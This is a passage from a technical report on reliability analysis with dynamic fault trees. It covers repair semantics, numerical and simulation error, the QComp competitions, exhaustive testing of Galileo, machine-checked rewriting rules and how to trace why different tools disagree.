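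Even a tree without dynamic gates can give different results depending on how repairs are modelled. Suppose two components under an AND gate each fail at rate 0.1 and are repaired at rate 1. If each has its own repair crew, the long-run fraction of time that both are down is (0.1/1.1)² = 0.0083. If one crew repairs them in turn, the fraction is 0.0164. File formats also specify repairs differently. FFORT files use `repair=1`, whereas Monti and colleagues use the attribute `EXT_repairPDF` and a separate line for the repair box.

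#### PAND gates

Two versions of the PAND gate give different results for PAND(A,B) when A and B fail at the usual rates of 0.1 and 0.5, A is repaired at rate 10, and B is never repaired. In Rauzy's gate, A's failure still counts after A is repaired, so the unreliability at time 1 is 0.0175, the same as without repair. The gate of Monti and colleagues requires A to be down when B fails, which lowers the unreliability to 0.0034.

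Both rules describe real systems. If A is the switch that brings in a standby unit, a repaired switch works as well as a new one, so the earlier fault should no longer count. If A is a seal whose failure lets water into a cabinet, a new seal doesn't remove the water, so B's later failure may still cause a short circuit. Rauzy sees no reason in principle to prefer either rule, and his proposed library of PAND gates would cover both.

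In a tree without repairs, a PAND gate stays fail-safe permanently if its right input, B, fails before its left input, A. Monti and colleagues define the gate so that it can still fail after B is repaired. If only B is repairable and the mission has no end, a gate that stays fail-safe after B fails first has a 0.167 probability of failing, while theirs is certain to fail, because A eventually fails and B then fails again.

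A repair can also make a failed gate work again. In the 2020 definition, the gate recovers only when its right input does. Budde and colleagues repeat this rule in words in 2022, but their list of gate states can also be read to mean that the gate recovers as soon as either input works. If repairs take an hour on average for A and 100 hours for B, the average outage is 100 hours under the first rule and about one hour under the second. The second rule is more realistic for the standby system, since a repaired switch can bring in the standby unit while the primary is still broken.

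These rules also affect how a tool can save computation time. Storm stops tracking the components below a fail-safe gate if nothing else uses them. That is sound only if the gate can never fail later, so extending this method to repairs would require more than adding repair rates to the Markov chain.

#### Spare gates and dependencies

A small file tests whether a spare gate returns to its first component:

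```
toplevel "G";
"G" csp "P" "C";
"P" lambda=0.5 repair=10;
"C" lambda=0.5 dorm=0.0;
```

Under the rule of Monti and colleagues, C goes back into storage as soon as P works again, and the unreliability at time 1 is 0.0205. If the gate could only move from left to right through its list, it would fail when C failed, even if P had been repaired and was available, and the unreliability would be 0.0902. FFORT's description, in which the gate tries its second component, then its third "and so on", fits this second rule better, but it doesn't cover repairs.

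Repairs can also make two gates compete for the same spare without a common trigger. The gates can fail hours apart because their only spare is broken, and both are waiting when it is repaired. Monti and colleagues require the analyst to specify a sharing policy that decides which gate gets the spare. Without such a policy, the analysis may give a range instead of a single value, even for a tree in which all components fail independently.

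Semantics for dependencies differ on whether the trigger damages the dependent component or only makes it unreachable. Suppose a network switch fails at a rate of 0.01 per hour and takes an hour to repair on average, and a processor that depends on it never fails by itself. If the processor only becomes unreachable, it is unavailable 1% of the time. If it fails with the switch and needs its own repair, which takes ten hours on average, it is unavailable about 9% of the time. Monti and colleagues use the first rule, and note that earlier semantics for DFTCalc's kind of process and for rare-event simulation use the second. Replacing the dependency with an OR gate produces the first rule, so this common rewriting can change the result for a repairable tree even when no gate depends on order.

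## Numerical and statistical error

Even when programs agree on the meaning of every gate, almost every method of calculating a probability from the resulting random process introduces some error. For programs that solve the Markov chain numerically, this error is usually much smaller than the differences caused by semantics. Katoen and Stoelinga list results from Galileo and CORAL for four trees that both programs could solve, and the results agree in every printed digit. Larger errors come mainly from very small probabilities, systems with repairs, and simulation.

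### Absolute and relative error

The *absolute error* is the difference between the printed and the exact answer. The *relative error* is that difference divided by the exact answer. The distinction hardly matters for a probability near 0.5, but an absolute tolerance of 0.0001 is too loose to check a probability of one in a billion. A program could return zero, or 0.00005, which is 50,000 times too high, and still be within the tolerance.

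Users need to know whether a program's tolerance limits the absolute or the relative error. Katoen does not say which kind he means by the bound of 10⁻⁴ in his speed comparison. The simulator in PRISM, a general-purpose probabilistic model checker, bounds only the absolute error. PRISM's developers could not use it in the 2020 edition of QComp, a competition for programs that calculate probabilities from formal models, because the rules required a bound on the relative error. The rules and results appear in the competition report by Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification*.

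### Cutting off the Poisson sum

To find the unreliability at a given time, Storm and PRISM use *uniformisation*, which replaces continuous time with a random number of steps. The program picks a rate q at least as high as the total rate of leaving any state. It then treats the chain as if a clock ticked at rate q, and at each tick the chain either moves or stays where it is. The number of ticks by time t has a Poisson distribution with mean qt, so the unreliability is

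$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} e^{-qt}\,\frac{(qt)^k}{k!}\,f_k$$

where $f_k$ is the probability that the system has failed after k ticks. The sum has infinitely many terms, and the program has to stop somewhere. Since $f_k$ is at most 1, the missing part can't exceed the probability of more ticks than the program has included.

For PAND(A,B) with rates 0.1 and 0.5 and a mission time of 1, q can be 0.6. The exact answer is 0.01748.

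| Ticks included | Sum so far | Most that can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| up to 2 | 0.01372 | 0.02312 |
| up to 3 | 0.01692 | 0.00336 |
| up to 4 | 0.01741 | 0.00039 |
| up to 5 | 0.01747 | 0.00004 |

Uniformisation is accurate and its error bound is reliable, but the number of steps grows with qt, the product of the uniformisation rate and the mission time. For a plant with a repair rate of about 1 per hour and a mission time of 10,000 hours, an error bound of 10⁻⁴ requires roughly 10,400 steps.

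An absolute tolerance can still produce a useless answer. If A and B each fail at 10⁻⁶ per hour, PAND(A,B) has an unreliability of 5 × 10⁻¹¹ over a ten-hour mission. The mean number of ticks is 0.00002, and the probability of two or more is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a program with a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ could stop after one tick. It would then print exactly zero, because the gate needs two failures. Setting the tolerance relative to the answer avoids this.

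Storm can solve many problems in exact fractions, which removes numerical error, but Hensel and colleagues report that this does not extend to time-bounded probabilities. Unreliability is a time-bounded probability, so Storm's value for it always has some numerical error.

### Stopping too early

The mean time to failure has no time limit, so programs calculate it differently. Without repairs, the chain never returns to an earlier state, and a program can work backwards from the failed states in a single pass. Repairs create loops. A common method for loops is *value iteration*, which starts with a guess for every state and improves all the guesses in repeated rounds. Programs traditionally stop when a round changes no value by more than a small fraction α of itself:

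$$|v_i - v_{i-1}| \le \alpha\, v_i$$

This rule measures how fast the values are changing, not how far they are from the answer. Suppose two pumps under an AND gate each fail at rate 10⁻⁶ per hour and are back in service an hour after a failure, on average. The first failure takes 500,000 hours on average, and the other pump fails before the repair is finished about once in a million times. The mean time to failure is therefore about 5 × 10¹¹ hours. If m is the current estimate, each round of value iteration replaces it with

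$$500{,}001 + (1 - 10^{-6})\,m$$

Starting from zero, the estimate reaches 2.5 × 10¹¹ hours after about 693,000 rounds. The next round adds 250,000 hours, one millionth of the estimate. This satisfies the rule for α = 10⁻⁶, PRISM's default, so the program stops at half the right answer. A limit on the number of rounds can prevent this. PRISM reports an error if a method has not converged after 10,000 rounds.

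Interval methods, which researchers introduced from 2014 onwards, solve the problem by calculating a lower value $v_l$ and an upper value $v_u$ together. The program stops only when

$$v_u - v_l \le \varepsilon\, v_l$$

If the upper value for the pumps starts at 10¹² hours, the interval after 693,000 rounds runs from 2.5 × 10¹¹ to 7.5 × 10¹¹, and the program continues. It needs about 14.5 million rounds to narrow the interval to one part in a million. Two later versions, *sound* and *optimistic* value iteration, find the upper value faster, and Storm offers all three.

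Sound value iteration's guarantee depends on correct code. *Competing with Probabilities* (Hartmanns, 2021) mentions a small bug in the method's published pseudocode that gave a wrong answer for one of 79 test models.

For static trees, Storm can also approximate the mean time to failure from many time points, as the area under the curve of reliability over time. Basgöze and colleagues describe two ways to choose the points. One adds up successive intervals until an interval contributes less than 10⁻¹², and the other uses a million points by default. Their printed formula integrates the unreliability instead of the reliability, which would give infinity for any system that eventually fails.

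### Rounding

Most programs store numbers in *double precision*, which keeps about 16 significant digits. Hensel and colleagues give the example of 0.1, which a computer can store only with an error of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. Such errors are harmless until a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers. The leading digits then cancel, leaving mostly rounding error.

The usual formula for one component's unreliability, $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, loses precision when λt is very small. If λt is 10⁻¹⁷, the computer rounds $e^{-\lambda t}$ to exactly 1, and the result is zero. A program that calculates unreliability as one minus reliability therefore can't return a value like 10⁻³⁰, however strict the tolerance. The formula for PAND(A,B) fails at larger values of λt because it subtracts two such terms. With both rates at 10⁻⁹ and a mission time of 1, the correct value is 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, but the rounding error in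 each term can be about 10⁻¹⁶, or 200 times that value. The computed result might be zero, far too large or negative.

Programmers can avoid most cancellation error by using a library function that calculates $e^x - 1$ accurately for small $x$, and by adding failure probabilities instead of subtracting survival probabilities from 1. Uniformisation helps because it sums only positive terms.

### Unexplored states

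When the whole chain is too large, Storm can build just part of it and still return safe bounds. It computes the lower bound as if the system never fails after entering an unexplored state, and the upper bound as if the system fails as soon as it enters one. In Katoen's example of a tree with four components, a first exploration gives an unreliability between 0.023 and 0.974, and exploring a few more states narrows this to between 0.145 and 0.535. Storm continues exploring until the bounds are as close as the user requires.

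In the five-state chain for PAND(A,B), leaving out everything after "B failed" gives a range from 0.0175 to 0.3935. DFTCalc and Storm happen to return these same two values for Katoen's tree. Here, exploring the "B failed" state reduces the range to the single value 0.0175, but more computing time would not narrow a range caused by non-determinism.

A wide range at least shows the user that the result is uncertain. If a program printed only the midpoint, the user would see 0.50 after the first exploration of Katoen's tree and 0.34 after the second, with no sign of that uncertainty. For very small probabilities, the bounds also need a relative tolerance. A range from 0 to 0.0001 meets an absolute tolerance of 0.0001 but is too wide to show whether a system meets a target of 10⁻⁹.

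### Adding up cut sets

Many programs for static fault trees first find the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of component failures that make the system fail. The quickest way to get a system failure probability from these sets is to add up their probabilities, which is known as the *rare-event approximation*. This sum counts any overlap more than once. For two independent events of probability 0.1 under an OR gate, it gives 0.20, while the exact answer is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19.

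The error shrinks quickly as the events become rarer. For two events, each with probability 0.0001, the sum is too high by only one part in 20,000. For twenty events, each with probability 0.1, the sum is 2, which is not a valid probability, whereas the exact answer is 0.88.

Some programs use the formula $1 - \prod(1 - p_i)$ instead, where $p_i$ is the probability of the i-th cut set. This gives 0.19 in the example and never exceeds 1, but the result is still too high when cut sets share a component. If the system fails when A and B fail or when A and C fail, and each component has a failure probability of 0.1, the sum is 0.0200, the product formula gives 0.0199, and the exact answer is 0.0190.

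Dropping unlikely cut sets saves time but lowers the computed failure probability. Discarding ten thousand sets with a probability of 10⁻¹² each could lower it by as much as 10⁻⁸, which matters if the total is of that size.

A binary decision diagram avoids both errors because it splits the calculation into cases that don't overlap. According to Basgöze and colleagues, XFTA can calculate its results from either cut sets or a decision diagram, so anyone comparing it with another program should record which method XFTA used.

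### Plain simulation

In a simulation of N independent runs, each run ends in failure with probability p. The variance of one run is p(1 − p), so the fraction of failures has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. Dividing by p gives the relative half-width:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}$$

| True probability | Failures expected in a million runs | Relative half-width | Runs needed for 5% |
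|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 2% | 150,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 6% | 1.5 million |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 20% | 15 million |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 62% | 150 million |

The relative precision of a simulation estimate depends on the number of simulated failures, so ten failures in a million runs give little more precision than ten in a thousand. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many runs.

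A 95% confidence interval should miss the true value one time in twenty. If a simulator ran all 369 FFORT benchmarks in Katoen's comparison, about 18 of its intervals should miss even if the simulator had no bugs. One miss is therefore weak evidence of a disagreement, and the sensible response is to repeat the simulation with a new random seed and more runs.

For rare failures, the standard interval misses the true failure probability p more often, because the formula uses the simulator's estimate in place of p. When the expected number of failures is ten, the interval contains p about 93% of the time. If p is 10⁻⁷ and each simulation has N = 10⁶ runs, about nine simulations in ten produce no failures. The formula then gives an interval from zero to zero, which is certain to be wrong. After a million runs without a failure, it is better to conclude that p is probably below 3 × 10⁻⁶.

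Stricter formulas guarantee 95% coverage for every value of p, but they can require far more runs. The Okamoto bound requires $\ln(2/0.05)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ runs for an absolute error of ε. Estimating a probability of 0.0001 to within 10% would take 18 billion runs, compared with about 4 million by the usual formula. In *The 2019 Comparison of Tools for the Analysis of Quantitative Formal Models*, Hahn, Hartmanns and colleagues describe the number of runs as prohibitive once p falls to about 10⁻⁴.

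### Simulating rare failures

Importance sampling, the method DFTRES uses, can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If a component fails with probability 10⁻⁵, for example, the simulator can make it fail in half the runs and give each of those failures a weight of 10⁻⁵/0.5 = 0.00002 instead of 1. The average is still 10⁻⁵, but the relative half-width after a million runs falls from 62% to 0.2%.

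In a dynamic tree, the weights must also account for when components fail. *Rare-Event Estimation for Dynamic Fault Trees* (2016) criticises earlier formulas for ignoring the order of events, which makes them valid only for static trees. For example, in PAND(A,B) with failure rates of 0.1 and 20, B nearly always fails first and the unreliability is 0.0050. If the simulator gave both components the same rate, A would fail first in half the runs in which both failed. Weights based only on which components had failed would then give an estimate of 0.0476. More runs would narrow the confidence interval around this wrong value.

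Even with correct weights, the interval can be misleading if the simulator raises the probability of only some causes of failure. For example, a system might fail if either A or B fails, each with probability 10⁻⁵, while the simulator raises only A's probability, to 0.5. In about 95% of simulations with 10,000 runs, B never fails on its own. The simulator then reports about 10⁻⁵ with a relative half-width of 2%, although the true value is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The interval is narrow because the sample contains no runs in which B alone fails, which would have widened it.

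DFTRES chooses its boosted rates automatically. For missions with a time limit, it also uses *forcing*, which makes the first component failure in each run happen before the deadline and reduces that run's weight to compensate. Budde and colleagues warn in their description of DFTRES that the coverage of its intervals "can fall considerably below 95%" because the distributions are extreme.

In tests on four FFORT trees, DFTRES reached its target of a 5% relative error even for unreliabilities of about 10⁻³⁰. It also estimated the unavailability, the long-run fraction of time that the system is down, in runs of 30 seconds to ten minutes. The relative width of the confidence intervals was around 10⁻⁵ and shrank roughly with the square root of the running time. These figures are DFTRES's own estimates of its precision, so they would not reveal a failure mode that the simulation had missed.

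*Importance splitting* copies runs that have moved closer to system failure and leaves the failure rates unchanged. Suppose a system fails when it reaches the third of three stages, and the probability of reaching each stage from the one before is 0.01. Of 10,000 runs, about 100 reach the first stage. The simulator makes 100 copies of each and continues, then does the same at the second stage, and about 100 copies eventually fail. Dividing those 100 failures by 10,000 × 100 × 100 gives an estimated failure probability of 10⁻⁶. Copies of the same run share a history, so the program can't treat them as independent when it calculates the confidence interval.

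*Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) presents a way to judge from the tree's structure how close a run is to failure, so the user doesn't have to define the stages for splitting. For the most reliable trees tested, splitting always gave narrower confidence intervals than plain simulation in the same time.

### What the QComp competitions found

The first QComp, in 2019, ran nine programs on up to 100 problems each and accepted a relative error of 0.001. The organisers calculated reference answers with the most trustworthy method available and invited the participants to refute them. Only one reference answer turned out to be wrong, because of an error in translating the model.

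With default settings, ePMC, mcsta and Storm returned wrong results on problems chosen from a model known to mislead value iteration, while PRISM reported an error. By default, modes, a simulator, rejected many problems because they left choices open or needed too many runs. When its developer configured it to settle choices as they arose and print its current estimate after 28 minutes, it solved some of these problems but returned wrong results for many others.

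The participants had agreed to use α = 10⁻⁶ in value iteration. They knew the correct answers, so without this agreement they could have tuned α until each program was just accurate enough, which ordinary users can't do. The rule was unfair to programs that spent extra time on guaranteed bounds.

The 2020 competition therefore had separate tracks for different levels of accuracy. Storm entered twice, once with automatic choice of method and once without. The table shows the number of wrong results where the organisers had a reference answer.

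| Track | Permitted relative error | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | none | Storm 0 |
| Exact method with rounding | 10⁻¹⁴ | mcsta 9, Storm without automatic choice 7, Storm 3 |
| Guaranteed bounds | 10⁻⁶ | Storm without automatic choice 1, all others 0 |
| Statistical | 5%, in 95% of cases | PRISM 1, Stamina 1, Storm without automatic choice 1, all others 0 |

The second track counted a result as wrong if it was off by more than one part in 10¹⁴, far less than matters in engineering, so its high count of wrong results is not necessarily alarming. Some mcsta runs stopped only because rounding had made two successive iterations identical. The third track is a better guide for reliability work, and the fact that only one of its results was wrong suggests that interval methods achieve the accuracy they guarantee.

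All three wrong results in the statistical track came from programs that don't simulate, so sampling error can't explain them. PRISM used the same guaranteed methods as in the third track. The competition report by Budde and colleagues gives no cause for the wrong results.

A further track with a tolerance of 0.001 allowed value iteration with the traditional stopping rule, and the number of wrong results rose. The stricter tolerance also affected the simulators, because reducing the relative error from 5% to 0.1% takes 2,500 times as many runs. The simulator modes solved 19 problems, down from 27.

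Both competitions drew on a collection that includes fault trees in Galileo format, but neither report names the trees or gives separate accuracy figures for them. DFTRES's results are the closest substitute. In 2020 the tool solved 10 of the 12 problems it supported in the statistical track, with no wrong results. At a tolerance of 0.001 it solved five according to the report's plot and two according to the text. The 2023 edition surveyed support for more advanced models and questions, such as stochastic games, instead of repeating the comparison on basic ones.

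## Faults in the programs and their specifications

Even with the right file, agreed semantics and a strict tolerance, a program can return a wrong answer because of a programming mistake. Coppit, Yang and colleagues (2005), in *Software Assurance by Bounded Exhaustive Testing*, describe a systematic search for such mistakes in Galileo. They ran Galileo on about 250,000 small trees and compared its answers with those of Nova, a slow solver they had written directly from a formal specification of dynamic fault trees. The search exposed eight faults in Galileo, three in the specification, and three in Nova.

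NASA was already using Galileo, for example on the International Space Station project. The team had tested every gate and some subtle combinations by hand, and *Developing a low-cost high-quality software tool for dynamic fault-tree analysis* mentions an earlier evaluation against commercial programs. Even so, several of the faults were new to the team.

### Running every small tree

The method assumes that most faults show up on at least one small input. If so, testing every input up to a modest size will find most of them. Here the size of a tree was its number of events (components and gates) plus its numbers of functional dependencies and sequence enforcers.

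The team wrote the rules for a valid tree in the logical language Alloy, and a program called TestEra searched for every structure that satisfied them. TestEra ran out of memory before listing all the trees with three events, such as one gate over two components. The team then had it generate only skeletons, with placeholders for details such as the type of gate, and used simple scripts to fill in every combination. The scripts turned 16 skeletons with four events into 1,571 trees. They took failure rates from a small set of values, so the experiment provides little evidence about numerical trouble at extreme rates.

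*Software Assurance by Bounded Exhaustive Testing* (Sullivan, Yang and colleagues, 2004), an earlier version of the study, gives the number of trees of each size. The constrained trees have a functional dependency, a sequence enforcer or one of each.

| Events | Constraints | Trees | Run in both programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | with and without | 312 | yes |
| 4 | with and without | 67,405 | yes |
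| 5 | without | 186,668 | yes |
| 5 | with | 48.8 million | no |
| 6 | without | 93.5 million | no |

The tests took about a week. Nova needed two minutes for a tree with six events, so running all the six-event trees would have taken 355 years. The team had hoped to test trees of this size because one of them has a doubtful meaning. In that tree, two spare gates use copies of the same replicated component, and when a copy fails, it is unclear which gate was using it. TestEra could generate the tree, but Nova was too slow for the tests to include it.

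The generator also had faults. An early script left out spare gates with a single input and trees in which two spare gates share a spare, although shared spares are a likely place for faults. The team found it useful to calculate how many trees of a given size should exist and compare that with the number generated, and this check once exposed an error.

### Deciding which program was wrong

When Galileo and Nova gave different answers, experts calculated the right one by hand, which is feasible for a tree with five events. A wrong answer from Galileo meant a fault in that program, but a wrong answer from Nova could mean a fault in either Nova or its specification, and the team had to find out which. For trees without dynamic gates, Galileo's separate static solver, which uses binary decision diagrams, gave a third answer.

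A single fault often caused thousands of disagreements, so the team diagnosed one tree, then either repaired the fault or marked every tree that would trigger it as an expected failure. They skipped the marked trees in the next round and repeated the process until every disagreement was explained. Skipping saves a lot of work, but a marked tree may also trigger a second fault, which goes unnoticed unless someone repairs the first and runs the tree again.

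Coppit and colleagues describe three of the fourteen faults, one of each kind.

### A spare gate that failed too early

The fault in Galileo involved a spare gate with two spares, where the failure of the first component also disables the second spare. With cold spares and a failure rate of 0.1 for each component, the file would be:

```
toplevel "G";
"G" csp "E1" "E2" "E3";
"D" fdep "E1" "E3";
"E1" lambda=0.1 dorm=0.0;
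"E2" lambda=0.1 dorm=0.0;
"E3" lambda=0.1 dorm=0.0;
```

When E1 fails, E3 fails with it and the gate switches to E2. The system fails when E2 does, so its unreliability at time 1 is $1 - 1.1\,e^{-0.1}$ = 0.0047, the same as for a pump with one cold reserve. When E1 failed, Galileo's chain instead moved directly to a state in which E2 was working but the gate had failed. With these rates, that would give an unreliability of $1 - e^{-0.1}$ = 0.0952, about twenty times the correct value.

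A difference in semantics cannot explain this result, because E2 is available and the gate should claim it whether a program applies the dependency before or after it evaluates the gate. An answer other than 0.0047 indicates a fault or a misread file, so this file is a good test for any current program.

The team had missed the fault because few users combine a functional dependency with several spares, and a figure like 0.0952 does not look wrong. Jahanian (2025) warns in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* that fault tree programs can hide the calculation from their users, so sound results often depend on the user's expertise. Even an expert would have had to work out a small tree by hand to notice this fault.

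### A missing check in Nova

Nova did not check whether components failed in an order that a sequence enforcer forbids, so the enforcer had no effect. For an AND gate with a sequence enforcer on its two components, which have failure rates of 0.1 and 0.5, Nova would have returned 0.0374, the value without the enforcer, instead of 0.0206.

The specification was correct on this point, but a programmer had left the check out when translating it into C++. About a quarter of the trees tested had a sequence enforcer, so the mistake could have caused thousands of disagreements in which Galileo was right. A team that treated Nova as the standard because it came from a formal specification might have changed Galileo to match Nova, introducing the same error.

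### Two solvers against one

The third example is a static tree, an AND gate over two identical copies of one component. In the file that Sullivan and colleagues print, the component has a failure rate of 0.01, and its attributes `cov` and `res` are set to 0 and 0.5. Nova and Galileo's dynamic solver, which both use Markov chains, gave the same answer, but Galileo's static solver gave a different one. The team concluded that the static solver was at fault, but their experts reported that its answer was correct according to the published method. The team then suspected that the two Markov solvers shared a mistake, but the experts calculated the Markov answer by hand and got the same result as the programs.

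One of the experts found an explanation after a weekend's work. The journal article that had shown the two methods to be equivalent assumed "sufficiently small" failure probabilities, without saying how small. Coppit and colleagues consider the component's rate of 0.01 too large and conclude that neither Markov solver should have returned an answer. They count the forgotten condition as a fault in the specification. According to Sullivan and colleagues, Galileo now warns users about high probabilities.

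This explanation can't be right as a general statement about Markov chains and decision diagrams. If two components fail independently at rate λ, a decision diagram multiplies their failure probabilities and gives $(1 - e^{-\lambda t})^2$ for the probability that both have failed by time t. The Markov chain moves at rate 2λ to a state with one failure and then at rate λ to the failed state, which gives $1 - 2e^{-\lambda t} + e^{-2\lambda t}$. The two expressions are equal for all λ and t. The methods also agree on every other static tree with independent exponential components, because both add up the probabilities of the same combinations of failures. Nor is a rate of 0.01 large in itself, since it gives a failure probability of just under 1% over a mission of length 1.

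However, the `cov` and `res` attributes make this tree unusual. They belong to a *coverage model*, which describes what happens when a component in a fault-tolerant computer develops a fault. FFORT defines `res` as the probability that the fault has no effect and the component recovers immediately. In the usual models, `cov` is the probability that the component is lost but the system isolates it and keeps running. The remaining faults are *uncovered* and bring down the whole system, however much redundancy it has. If Galileo used the attributes in this way, half the faults in this tree have no effect and the other half bring down the system.

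The two methods can then differ, depending on whether a recovered component can develop another fault. A Markov chain normally allows this, with each copy producing fatal faults at rate 0.005, so the system fails at rate 0.01 and its unreliability is $q = 1 - e^{-0.01t}$. A simple decision-diagram model might instead allow each copy at most one fault, with probability $q$, and treat half of those faults as fatal. The system then survives with probability $(1 - q/2)^2$, and its unreliability is $q - q^2/4$.

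| Mission time | Repeated faults possible | At most one fault per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00995 | 0.00993 |
| 10 | 0.0952 | 0.0929 |
| 100 | 0.632 | 0.532 |

This reconstruction fits the story well. The answers are almost equal when the probabilities are small and move apart as they grow, as one would expect from the forgotten condition. But the difference would come from how repeated faults are treated, and a program could remove it and still use decision diagrams. If each copy had a probability of $1 - e^{-0.005t}$ of a fatal fault, the diagram would give exactly the Markov answer at any mission time. On this reading, the Markov solvers had correctly solved a reasonable model.

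The published accounts do not resolve this question, because they give neither the mission time nor the conflicting answers. Methods for including coverage without a Markov chain existed by then. Doyle, Dugan and Patterson-Hine (1995), in *A combinatorial approach to modeling imperfect coverage*, presented one for a problem previously thought to need a Markov model, and Doyle, Dugan and Boyd (1995), in *Combinatorial-models and coverage*, built coverage into decision diagrams. There is no record of which assumption Galileo's static solver made about repeated faults.

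The diagnosis also affected the rest of the experiment. Sullivan and colleagues mention marking trees with "inappropriately high failure rates" as expected failures. If coverage was the real cause, this would have excluded ordinary trees on which the solvers should have agreed, and other faults could have been missed.

### Why agreement can mislead

The team had assumed that if Nova agreed with one of Galileo's solvers, the other must be wrong. But programmers working separately can make some of the same mistakes, especially when they work from the same specification. This is a known weakness of *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and compare the results.

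Suppose each of two solvers mishandles one tree in 20. If their faults are independent, both mishandle one tree in 400, and they will probably give different answers for it. But if half of each solver's faults come from a shared specification, both return the same wrong answer for one tree in 40. An answer they agree on then has about a 2.6% chance of being wrong, compared with 5% for an answer from one solver.

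Galileo and Nova used the same method, and the team had also reconstructed the specification partly by studying Galileo's code. They consulted experts too and deliberately departed from the code in places, but a misunderstanding in Galileo could still have passed through the specification into Nova. No third solver was available to reveal such an error in the dynamic gates.

Katoen's example, in which B reaches a PAND gate by two routes, illustrates the problem. It has two gates and two components, so it is within the range of sizes the experiment covered, as is the version in which B triggers A. Two programs that follow the same rules would agree on both trees, so the experiment could not have shown that other programs would compute 0.0175 where these two compute 0.3935.

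### Repeating the experiment

Comparable tests of today's fault tree programs are hard to find. Katoen's comparison of Storm, DFTCalc and DFTRES covers only run time. The QComp competitions checked the answers of probabilistic model checkers against each other, but on a limited set of models chosen by people, who tend to choose models that make sense. Such a set could miss faults like the one in Galileo's spare gate, which showed up in a tree that probably no engineer had ever drawn.

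Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle. At a tenth of a second per tree, 100 processor cores could analyse the 93.5 million trees with six events in 26 hours. Separating faults from intended differences would be harder, because Storm and DFTCalc deliberately treat simultaneous failures differently. Testers would have to predict the answer under each program's rules, or exclude all trees in which simultaneous failures can occur and accept that some faults would go undetected.

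### Machine-checked rewriting rules

Testing can't show that a program is right for trees larger than the ones tested, but a proof can, at least for one step of the calculation. Many programs simplify a tree before solving it, and Junges and colleagues published a catalogue of 29 rules for doing so. RWTH Aachen's *Paper at SEFM 2019* announced proofs of such rules in the theorem prover HOL4. Katoen says the proofs cover 22 rules and took 1,500 lines and about 80 hours.

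The definitions Elderhalli and colleagues used in HOL4 two years earlier show how such a proof works. Each event has a failure time, which is infinite if the event never happens. An AND gate fails at the later of its inputs' failure times and an OR gate at the earlier. PAND(A,B) fails when B fails, provided A fails no later than B; otherwise it never fails. To show that AND(A, OR(A,B)) is equivalent to A, for example, the prover checks that max(A, min(A,B)) = A for all failure times A and B.

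A theorem prover also makes it harder to forget a condition. With inclusive PAND gates, an AND gate over PAND(A,B) and PAND(B,A) fails if A and B fail at the same instant. If a common trigger with rate 0.1 disables both A and B, this has a probability of 0.0719 by time 1. A program might delete the AND gate as impossible to satisfy, which would reduce that probability to zero. The rule allowing this deletion could not be proved in HOL4 without the condition that A and B never fail together. Likewise, a HOL4 theorem would have had to include the condition on small probabilities that the Galileo team overlooked in a journal article.

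The proofs hold only for the definitions they start from. Under the HOL4 definitions, Katoen's tree is equivalent to B alone. Replacing the tree with B is correct for Storm but would change DFTCalc's answer.

The 22 proofs also leave out spare gates and functional dependencies, the two constructs whose combination Galileo got wrong. The proofs cover the rules but not the code that applies them. Elderhalli and colleagues point out that the simplification code in model checkers generally has no formal proof, so a programmer could still omit a condition when implementing a proven rule, much as Nova's programmer omitted the check on the order of failures.

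## Finding the cause of a disagreement

An analyst with two different probabilities for the same tree has to work out whether the cause is a misread file, different semantics, numerical error or a programming fault. It makes sense to start with the quick checks, because an undetected input error can invalidate the later ones. For example, tracing a failure through the gates wastes time if one program was given the wrong mission time.

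The following case has invented outputs. In the pumping station described earlier, bus B powers both the main pump and the switch that starts the reserve pump, and A is the switch's electronics. This version also stops if both of its control computers fail:

```
toplevel "Station";
"Station" or "Z" "Control";
"Control" and "C1" "C2";
"Z" pand "X" "B";
"X" or "A" "B";
"A" lambda=0.1 dorm=0.0;
"B" lambda=0.5 dorm=0.0;
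"C1" lambda=0.0005 dorm=0.0;
"C2" lambda=0.0005 dorm=0.0;
```

For a mission time of 1, program P prints 0.3935 and program Q prints 0.0175. Simulator R gives 0.0174 ± 0.0003 from a million runs.

### Confirm the input

The analyst should run the same file in every program and note each program's version, options and mission time, and whether its output is reliability or unreliability. Storm prints its command-line arguments above the result. It can also export the tree it has read as JSON, so the analyst can compare the tree's gates and rates with those in the original file.

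A tool's command-line options can affect the result as much as the model file does. The command in Storm's *DFTs for vehicle guidance systems* includes `--firstdep`, whose name suggests that it fixes which dependency takes effect first. Repeating the calculation without it might give a different answer.

Files with a single component test the rates and the mission time without involving any gates. Every program should return 0.0952 for A and 0.3935 for B. P's answer for the whole station equals the answer for B alone, so P may have ignored the PAND gate.

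Comparing results at several mission times also helps, and Storm can calculate them in one call with `--timepoints`. If one program has every rate ten times too high, its answer at any time t equals the other's at 10t. At time 20, P prints 1.000 for the station, while Q prints 0.167, a value that has almost stopped rising. Stretching the time axis cannot turn one curve into the other, so a wrong time unit is not the whole explanation.

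### Tighten the tolerance

Next, the analyst gives P and Q a stricter tolerance and R four million runs. If numerical error caused the gap, the answers should move towards each other. P and Q still print 0.3935 and 0.0175, and R now gives 0.0175 ± 0.00013. Sampling error was already an implausible explanation, because P's answer was nearly 2,900 standard errors from R's first estimate.

A gap that stays the same can have causes other than a difference in semantics. Stricter tolerances don't remove rounding error, and more runs don't correct wrong weights in importance sampling. Two programs may also report opposite ends of the same range of probabilities. Storm's output helps identify this last case because it includes the model type and the quantity calculated. "CTMC" means a Markov chain with no unresolved choices, and `Pmin` means the lowest probability.

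The example runs in Storm's guide don't specify the minimum or the maximum, and those that calculate a failure probability all print `Pmin`. A default run on a tree with open choices would therefore probably report the lowest possible failure probability. Storm has options for calculating the minimum and the maximum, and the analyst should use both before comparing results.

### Look for shared causes

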